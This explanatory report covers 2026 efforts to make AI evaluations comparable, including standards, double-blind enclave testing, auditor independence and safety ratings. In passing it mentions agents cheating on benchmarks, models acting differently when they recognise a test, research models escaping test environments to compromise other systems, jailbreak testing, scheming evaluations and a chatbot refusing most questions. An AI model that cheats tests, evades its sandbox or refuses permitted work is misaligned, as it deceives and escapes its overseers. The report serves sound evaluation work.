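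For the second stage, the Network's later guidance has three principles based on the draft: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. These can conflict. For example, if a hospital wants a model to summarize patients' notes, the most realistic test would use the hospital's own instructions and software, but its scores would not be comparable with published ones. Running a standard test as well would provide comparable scores but cost more.

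CAISI took comments until March 31. It did not plan to publish them, but some commenters published their own. The Princeton researchers who had found grading errors in tau-bench wrote about the reliability of agents, which an average score can hide. If one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and another has an 80% chance on every task, both average 80%. But if each takes the whole test five times, the first completes 80 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

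*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group called The Box Commons, points out that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results. It asks CAISI to cover tests for certification and to treat behavioural safety as a separate subject. An insurer comparing two companies needs results from the same test, but the NIST draft helps each evaluator choose its own.

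In separate advice on agents that cheat, NIST suggests setting standard rules for what agents may do on each benchmark, partly to make different evaluators' results more comparable. For example, if one evaluator lets agents search the web and another does not, only the first evaluator's agents can find the answers online.

CAISI had promised guidance on other kinds of evaluation. On November 24, under its new name, CAISSI, it released a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

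### What happened when three governments ran the same test?

The Network ran joint tests before it wrote guidance. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes one such test, in which institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US tested a model on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes then debugged their code together and found they had extracted answers differently and set different token limits for the model's written reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

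The institutes described the new results as aligned, but the UK and US scores were still 1.6 points apart. The scores came with margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 problems. The gap is about two standard errors of the difference between the scores, so there may have been another difference in procedure that nobody found.

The institutes also learned that how far they adapted a test to get the best performance from a model could significantly change the results. The exercise led them to discuss registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. They had to debug the test together even though they represented cooperative governments and were using a public benchmark in which each question has one correct numerical answer.

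### The Network's guidance of July 2026

AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first guidance document on July 23, after a meeting in Seoul. The document, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It still cites the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2. Among other things, it asks evaluators to:

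- define the ability they want to measure and explain why the benchmark measures it;
- avoid benchmarks on which the strongest models all score close to the maximum;
- decide whether automatic scoring suits the purpose, since it can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily mark;
- keep separate items for early experiments, tuning and the final score;
- begin with small runs, and read transcripts to look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model has noticed the test;
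- state whether the model's safeguards were on or off;
- keep full logs, including those of any grader model, with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

To find out whether a provider is serving a damaged version of a model, the Network suggests comparing results on the early-experiment items with the developer's published scores. This may not work well in practice, because the Network recommends only about two to five such items. If a fault cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the model would still get at least four of five items right about a third of the time.

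Comparing results with the developer's can also bias an evaluation. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score is below the developer's will correct errors that lower the score and leave errors that raise it. To avoid this, evaluators should investigate unexpectedly high scores just as carefully.

The guidance does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, uplift, expert-level work and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. For agents, whose scores depend on the most settings, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2. The Network also does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should take first.

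### The EU Code and formal standards

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary too, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models. As the Network notes, an appendix to that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in the method. The empty replies that gave Pythia a score of zero were a failure of internal validity.
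- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. An agent that does well only because it found the answers online has not shown that it can do similar work.
- Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the evaluation and get consistent results.

Two companies could meet all three requirements and still publish scores that nobody can compare. Suppose each company's model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt. One company allows a single attempt and reports 30%. The other allows ten, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If both describe their methods fully, an outsider can reproduce both results. Either rule could also be realistic, depending on whether the user can recognize a correct solution.

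International standards mostly do not cover how to compare AI models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. A certificate shows that the organization has suitable procedures, but two certified companies may test their models quite differently. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, is closer to benchmark testing, but it covers machine-learning classifiers, such as spam filters, and does not specify how to test an agent.

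The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the start of these rules has been postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, which gives companies more time to prepare.

### US commitments since August 2026

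In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. The framework came weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The public knows little about how the US government evaluates models. The group Protect Democracy requested the evaluation policy under freedom-of-information law and sued to get it. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes them as revealing the policy only "very partly". There are good reasons to keep test questions about hacking secret. Secrecy about the number of attempts, the budget or the scoring method is harder to justify, because outsiders need these details to judge whether the government tests all companies equally.

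On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

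Internal controls are a company's own procedures for managing risk, such as rules on who must approve a release and who may access a model's weights. An auditor can check whether a company follows them without running any benchmark. The minimum standards would therefore make test results comparable only if they also specified how to test.

These documents differ in how far they go:

| Document | Stage | Who follows it | Does it require comparable tests? |
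|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026 | Evaluators who choose to | No |
| The Network's guidance | Published in July 2026 | Evaluators who choose to | Asks for identical scoring, but lets prompts and settings depend on the purpose |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Published | Companies that sign | No, only valid and reproducible ones |
| US framework for testing hacking abilities | Final since August 2026 | Companies that take part | Not known publicly |
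| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, standards due in January 2027 | Companies that sign | Its deadlines concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls |

Stronger rules may follow, as California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Governments can also set conditions as customers, since a purchasing agency can require every bidder to take the same test without a new law. CAISI has an agreement with the federal purchasing agency to support evaluations of AI for USAi, a government AI service.

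### Access, time and the right to publish

A common test is of little use if some companies don't let evaluators run it properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define that term.

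Time limits how many runs an evaluator can complete, especially when the provider restricts how many agents can run at once. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, an agent needs three hours for each, and the evaluator wants ten runs of each task. That is 3,000 hours of work, which takes two and a half days with 50 agents running at once and twelve and a half days with ten. Reading the logs takes additional time. With ten agents, an evaluator who has one week would have to give up almost half the runs.

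Unequal access can also make a less cooperative company's model look safer than an equally dangerous model from another company. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score favors the developer, and evaluators with less time may find fewer of those abilities. An evaluator with three weeks may find a way to get a model to carry out a cyberattack that an evaluator with three days would have missed.

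On ordinary leaderboards, where a high score is good, extra access can help a company look better. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading company tried 27 private versions of a model on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published the best. Part of such a result is luck. If the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will be about two points too high on average.

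Outside researchers face other barriers when they use public services. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, based on a review of seven companies' policies, notes that companies can restrict accounts and that many block certain requests, which makes safety problems harder to find. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime may look just like a criminal to the provider. Evaluators who depend on a company's API may also hesitate to criticize the company. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* considered this dependence a better criticism of evaluators than their personal ties to AI companies. The commenter reasoned that so few people have the necessary expertise that some will inevitably move between evaluators and AI companies.

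Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model shortly before release is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

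Anthropic and OpenAI set different terms for outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have access similar to employees', and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

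An evaluator's right to publish matters for comparisons because a company that could block unfavourable results would have a better public record than an equally risky company that could not. If its contract allowed, an evaluator working with either company could at least state that a redaction had removed a number needed for a comparison.

### Why is access alone not evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access AI companies have promised produces useful results. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still produce a report that readers can't compare with others, because evaluators elsewhere used a different test. Good access also doesn't solve problems of method. METR saw enough of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs to find the cheating, but still could not get a robust estimate of the model's time horizon.

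Independence is a further concern. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff and needs the company's permission to return next year may become less critical without breaking any rules.

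Without access, however, there may be no evidence at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for disclosing this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Access is therefore necessary, but to produce evidence that others can use, evaluators also need to settle their questions and methods before they begin and keep enough of the record for another evaluator to check.

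### How the double-blind pilot hid the test and the model

An evaluator who tests a hosted model sends the questions to the company that runs it. If the questions get into the company's training data, even by accident, its later models may score too high. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. With an open model, an evaluator can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the test privately. The developer of a closed model will rarely agree to that, because anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for it or following the developer's rules.

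Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an effective evaluation has to protect both sides. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that tried to do this. It used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the hardware encrypts the memory, so that not even the computer's owner can read it. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

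1. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud computer and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for a report on the software it is running. The processor calculates a hash for each layer of the software, a code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the report with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. Each also sends a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
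4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to work with.
5. Each uploads its real material to the enclave through an encrypted connection. Either can black out confidential parts of its code.
6. Each reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a program checks that they use only functions from an approved list. These functions can do calculations such as adding two tables of numbers, but they cannot send data out of the enclave.
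7. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed beforehand.

AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed before and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. AVERI's staff then evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

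OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote PySyft, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the prompts or the answers and the evaluators could not see the weights. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, with GPT-2 as the model and five rows of a biology dataset as the test.

### What the pilot left to trust

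The procedure did not fully work in practice. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts, and rewriting them with open-source components would have been too much work for the pilot. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. In principle, the uninspected code could have copied the prompts, which step 6 should rule out. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the process needs private signing keys.

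Google's role as the cloud provider was another weakness. The case for enclaves is that a customer can reasonably doubt that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would work together, as they would have to, to break the protection. But here the cloud provider also owned the model, and the evaluators were trying to hide their questions from it. Google's services also signed and verified the report in step 3. There is no sign that Google misused this position. A future test could provide stronger evidence by running on another company's cloud and having an independent body verify the report.

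Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) note in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log requests have long kept outside evaluators' questions confidential. These are easier to arrange than double-blind tests. Hardware is not the main obstacle to double-blind tests, since encryption added less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. The extra protection of double-blind testing is most valuable when an accidental leak would ruin a costly test or when the questions themselves are dangerous.

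The technical report gives no scores, and the pilot tested only one company's model. But several developers could bring their models to enclaves with the same questions and scoring code, and the hashes would prove that nobody had changed that code between tests. A fair comparison would also require the evaluator to choose token limits and reasoning effort, and to check that the model in the enclave matched the one that customers use. Tests on live websites would be difficult because the enclave has to restrict outgoing messages.

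### AITE, NIST's programme with blind data

In July 2026, NIST launched its own programme for testing models on hidden questions, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it provides exclusive data for grading models in selected fields. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. It starts with vision-language models, which work with both images and text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, hiding the data beforehand should make the results more objective than those of public benchmarks.

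Unlike the written guidance, AITE could provide a common set of questions from a body that does not sell models. But its first subjects are too narrow to show much about how safe a general chatbot or coding agent is.

Keeping data blind is also hard after the first test. If NIST sent its questions to a hosted model, the provider would receive them, so NIST would need a contract, an enclave or new questions for the next round. New questions may be easier, so NIST would have to run old models on them too, as METR did when it enlarged its set of tasks. Some of those models may no longer be available.

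Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could see them. A programme with hidden data could reduce the risk of undetected mistakes by letting a few independent experts review the questions under a confidentiality agreement, then publishing each set once it is no longer in use.

### Who should choose the auditor?

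Even with good tests and full access, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to stand between companies and auditors. It would have four parts:

- a clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of AI auditing firms;
- formal accreditation, with minimum standards that auditors must meet;
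- funding for new auditors, from fees that companies choose to pay;
- neutral assignment, so that the clearinghouse and not the company decides who does each audit.

The proposal compares this with financial audits, where public companies use auditors accredited by an independent board under government oversight, and with car safety, where buyers don't rely on manufacturers' own crash tests. The crash-test comparison is more demanding because those tests put different cars through the same kind of crash.

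Having the clearinghouse assign auditors neutrally would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but it would not make audits comparable. Suppose five competent auditors would rate the same model's risk at 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70. A company that knows their habits could choose the one who would give a rating of 60. Random assignment would give an average of 65, which is fairer overall, but two equally risky companies could still get 60 and 70 from different auditors. To prevent that, the clearinghouse would also have to specify the tests, budgets and scoring, or have one auditor examine both companies.

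Because the fee is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay out. This would matter less if government agencies or insurers dealt only with companies that took part. Accreditation could also favour large firms that can afford the paperwork, although the proposed funding for new auditors is meant to help.

Political influence is a harder problem. The authors argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and conclude that Congress should give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors rather than rely on agencies for all the technical work. But an agency under political pressure could influence which auditors get accredited and which companies they examine. A published rule for assigning audits, such as a random draw from all accredited auditors without a conflict of interest, would make interference easier to detect.

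## Can comparable scores make companies compete on safety?

AI companies already compete for the best capability scores, and some people hope that published safety scores would make them compete on safety too. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies gain by being safer than their rivals. In a 2023 policy statement, Anthropic gave it as a reason for sharing data from red teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave. Developers and researchers had downloaded one of these datasets hundreds of thousands of times. Advocates of safety benchmarks add that a recognized score would give researchers a goal to build careers on and regulators something to measure.

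Benchmark results have influenced AI funding before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how poor results on a US military speech-recognition benchmark in 1987 helped dry up funding for AI. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, helped restore it.

For safety scores to have a similar effect, four things have to be true:

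- the test measures safety;
- the scores are comparable and public;
- buyers, regulators, insurers or employees act on them;
- becoming safer is the cheapest way for a company to improve its score.

If any of these fails, companies may compete on something other than safety. For example, if blocking a few sensitive topics raises the score as much as making the model safer, and costs less, companies will block the topics.

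### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that AVERI used in the double-blind pilot, gives chatbots a grade that a buyer can understand without reading a technical report. The benchmark covers twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice. According to MLCommons, each language has about 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Each test consists of one message and one reply.

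Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain the scoring. Several grader models judge whether each reply violates the benchmark's standard, and people check a small share of the replies. MLCommons keeps the rule for combining the graders' verdicts secret, so that developers can't tune their models to it. The score S is the percentage of replies that violate the standard, so lower is better. Most grades depend on how this compares with a reference score:

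S* = S / S_ref

The reference comes from the two best-scoring systems that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores, which guarantees that at least two such systems get a grade of Good or better. The English grades that it lists by name in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* are:

| Grade | Condition | Systems |
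|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | None |
| Very Good | S* up to 0.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to 3 | Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without output moderation |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | OLMo 7B |

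The relative scale could keep pressure on companies to improve safety. Suppose 0.9% of a chatbot's replies violate the standard and the reference score is 2%. The chatbot's S* is 0.45, and its grade is Very Good. If small open models improve until the reference score falls to 0.5%, the same chatbot's S* rises to 1.8 and its grade drops to Fair.

Mistral's results show that a company can raise its grade with little effort. Adding output moderation, a filter that checks replies before the user sees them, moved both of its models from Fair to Good. The filter makes the product safer for customers who keep it, but doesn't help anyone who downloads the model and runs it without the filter. MLCommons therefore treats the model with the filter and the model without it as different systems. It also forbids companies from advertising a grade for a system whose weights, instructions or safety features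 differ from those tested.

The grades are also uncertain. MLCommons tuned its graders to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they often flag harmless ones, and the resulting error can span more than one grade. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the graders also over-flag the reference systems, which cancels much of the bias. This correction works only if the graders make mistakes equally often for every system. Suppose 1% of replies from both a chatbot and the reference are really harmful, but the graders flag 3.2% of the chatbot's replies and 2% of the reference's. S* is then 1.6, so the chatbot gets Fair even though it gives harmful replies no more often than the reference.

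The score also doesn't measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every request would commit no violations and earn a grade of Excellent, so a buyer needs a separate test of whether it answers harmless questions.

All the systems in the table date from 2024, and companies have since replaced most of them. MLCommons has newer results for a draft benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 models got lower safety grades under attack, and that the average safety score for text models fell by 19.81 points. Buyers can learn that a model with a good grade in ordinary testing may get a lower one under attack. But MLCommons doesn't name the models while a benchmark is in development, so no company can gain or lose customers over these results.

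### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's main findings were:

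| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Obeying the system message when a user contradicts it | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
| Not scheming, meaning deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

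These results don't produce an overall winner, because a ranking would depend on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Suppose one model answers 15 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 70, while another gets 45 right, 45 wrong and refuses 10. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, both score zero. If a wrong answer loses two points, the first scores −15 and the second −45.

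OpenAI warned that the tests were not "apples-to-apples" comparisons. One test gave Claude messages that people had found while searching for ways to defeat particular OpenAI models, so it may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. In one jailbreak scenario, the automatic grader's mistakes made Claude look worse than o3, and the difference disappeared once OpenAI accounted for those mistakes.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before the companies published their findings on August 27, and reported that it had improved in several areas where Anthropic had found weaknesses. OpenAI also said these areas were already priorities. The cross tests may have strengthened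 those priorities, but there is no evidence that they changed what OpenAI did.

OpenAI concluded that more standardization would make such exercises easier. Anthropic (2026) moved towards this in summer 2026 by running the same simulations of misbehaviour on models from six developers, including itself. This makes the conditions more equal, but Anthropic still designed the test and is one of the competitors.

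### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies instead of individual models. The stated purpose of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is to make safety practices comparable and so put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators.

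| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

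The experts judge policies, research, news reports and benchmark results, and each decides how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Small differences can change a letter grade. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. If one of seven equally weighted experts had scored it 0.3 points higher, a single step on the scale, its average would have risen by 0.04, enough to keep its C+.

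A company's willingness to share information may also affect its grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies with the lowest scores, did not answer the institute's survey. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or companies that don't answer may get less credit for what they do. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

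The index therefore compares companies by expert opinion, and it can cover things no benchmark can measure, such as who has the authority to stop a release. But a buyer can't use it to find out whether one company's chatbot is less likely than another's to help with a crime.

### Has a published comparison changed what a company does?

The clearest change after the Safety Index is in disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in December 2025 five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and answering a survey does not in itself make a company safer.

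Over the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approach certain danger levels, with some citing conditions that depend on what competitors do. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got lower grades in July, one got a higher grade and three stayed the same. We don't know what the companies would have done without the index, but it did not stop them from weakening their promises. Anthropic still came first, because a company can weaken its promises and keep its lead if its rivals weaken theirs at least as much.

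Safety frameworks, documents in which companies describe how they will handle their models' dangerous abilities, have spread from company to company. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's, which is slow for a competitive response in this industry. Several companies expanded their frameworks as deadlines for complying with US and European rules approached, so they may have been responding to the law.

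Companies that serve models responded most quickly. Groq and Microsoft probably fixed their versions of gpt-oss-120B between two editions of Artificial Analysis's chart of providers. The chart measured accuracy, which customers notice and pay for, and the fix probably cost little. Safety measures that slow a release or block profitable uses cost far more.

None of this is good causal evidence. A better test would compare published scores with similar scores that stayed private. For example, MLCommons could pick six of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories at random and publish companies' grades only for those. Suppose a year later violating replies had fallen from 2% to 1% in the published categories and from 2% to 1.4% in the private ones. Publication would account for about 0.4 points of the improvement, and the other 0.6 would have happened anyway. The experiment would need many models,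 because the two groups of six categories could differ by chance.

### Benchmark set-ups that change between releases

Companies can also improve their scores by changing the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post of May 2026 by the writer of OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, lists how developers have run that benchmark:

| Models | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
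| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, without the planning tool or reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently as for Claude 4, averaged over 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning turned on, averaged over 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 runs |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 tasks, averaged over 4 runs |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, averaged over 10 runs |

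More runs only make a score more precise, but leaving out tasks, adding a tool or turning on reasoning can raise or lower it.

OpenAI has changed how it tests its models on AIME, the mathematics competition. For o1, it let the model answer each problem 64 times and used the most common answer, and for o3 it used 8 attempts. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the voting and allowed tools instead. If a model solved a problem in 40% of single attempts and its wrong answers were all different, the most common of 64 answers would almost always be correct.

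The post's explanation is mostly innocent. The weeks before a launch are chaotic, and if three of ten runs fail for technical reasons, a company may report five rather than delay the release. Reiter (2025), however, thinks OpenAI promoted SWE-bench Verified, its modified version of SWE-bench, to make its own models look better. OpenAI later published its own critique of that version, so this remains unproven. Whatever the motive, a safety score would be just as hard to compare if its set-up changed with every release.

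The post proposes that independent organizations run all the benchmarks that companies report when they launch a model. Companies would submit the model at least a week before release. If a company wanted to use its own scaffold, the evaluator would publish that result alongside one from a standard setup. Until such organizations exist, companies could agree on shared methods and sign a joint report.

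According to the post, companies have little incentive to join, but once one does, it could present itself as the transparent one and make every refusal conspicuous. The Safety Index's 2026 survey offers a small test of this idea. Four companies refused to answer it even though five rivals answered, so being conspicuous was not enough to persuade them.

### Car ratings and accounting rules

The post's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. At first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later.

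That story is weaker evidence than it looks, because developing a car takes years and Volvo must have done most of the engineering before the first ratings came out. In its early months, Euro NCAP was mainly revealing which cars were already safer. Revealing this can still start a race to the top if it helps the safer company win customers, but to see whether it did, we would have to look at cars that manufacturers designed after the ratings began.

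WardsAuto, a car-industry publication, reports that Euro NCAP's ratings have reduced fatal collisions in Europe while US figures remain high, but this comparison can't show that the ratings made the difference. The United States began its own car-rating programme in 1979, long before Europe, and the two regions also differ in speed limits, road design, vehicle size and traffic laws.

Stronger evidence would show that people in highly rated cars suffer fewer injuries in real crashes than people in similar cars with low ratings. This would establish that the ratings measure safety. To establish that they also increased it, the evidence would have to show that manufacturers improved the tested features faster than new laws and ordinary technical progress would have led them to.

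Car ratings also show that keeping a test useful takes continued work. According to Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025*, 98% of the models tested in 2025 got at least four out of five stars. Cars may have become very safe, but manufacturers have little reason to improve further when nearly every model gets a high rating. Euro NCAP now plans to update its tests every three years and to assess driver-assistance systems in real driving as well as on a test track.

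The new tests also make it harder to design a car just to score well on them. *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026*, published by AB Dynamics, which sells test equipment, explains that earlier tests used mostly fixed conditions. The number of variations for driver-assistance systems has roughly doubled, to more than 1,200. Giving a chatbot many versions of a dangerous request serves the same purpose and has the same drawback, which is that testing takes longer. Car manufacturers are struggling to complete all the tests in time.

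Supporters of car safety ratings still see a need for laws. In its statement *Euro NCAP*, the European Transport Safety Council praises the 2026 tests and asks the European Commission to model its next safety regulation on them. In this view, voluntary ratings show that a safety feature is practical, and the law then requires every manufacturer to include it.

The post's other precedent, financial accounting, has even less to do with voluntary competition. The United States adopted common accounting rules after the Great Depression exposed misleading accounts, and in 2002, after more scandals, it created a board to oversee auditors. Public companies must follow these rules. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other fields, where strict evaluation followed a crisis. Accounting is good evidence that shared rules make companies' figures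 comparable, but crises and the law pushed companies to adopt them.

### Do safety scores only measure capability?

A more capable model may get a better safety score because it understands the questions better. A 2024 paper used the term "safetywashing" for the danger that companies will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. If safety and capability scores rise together, a company can improve its safety score just by making its model more capable, which it was going to do anyway. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026) cites later analyses in which many safety benchmarks tracked capability. Cisco also complains that AILuminate's ordinary test uses only single messages. This is correct, although Cisco sells AI security products and runs a competing leaderboard.

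Low capability can also make a model look safe. In a pilot study with images, Ghosh and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to drink from a pictured bottle of bleach. Some open models avoided harmful answers only because they had misunderstood the questions, so a later version that understood them might give more harmful answers.

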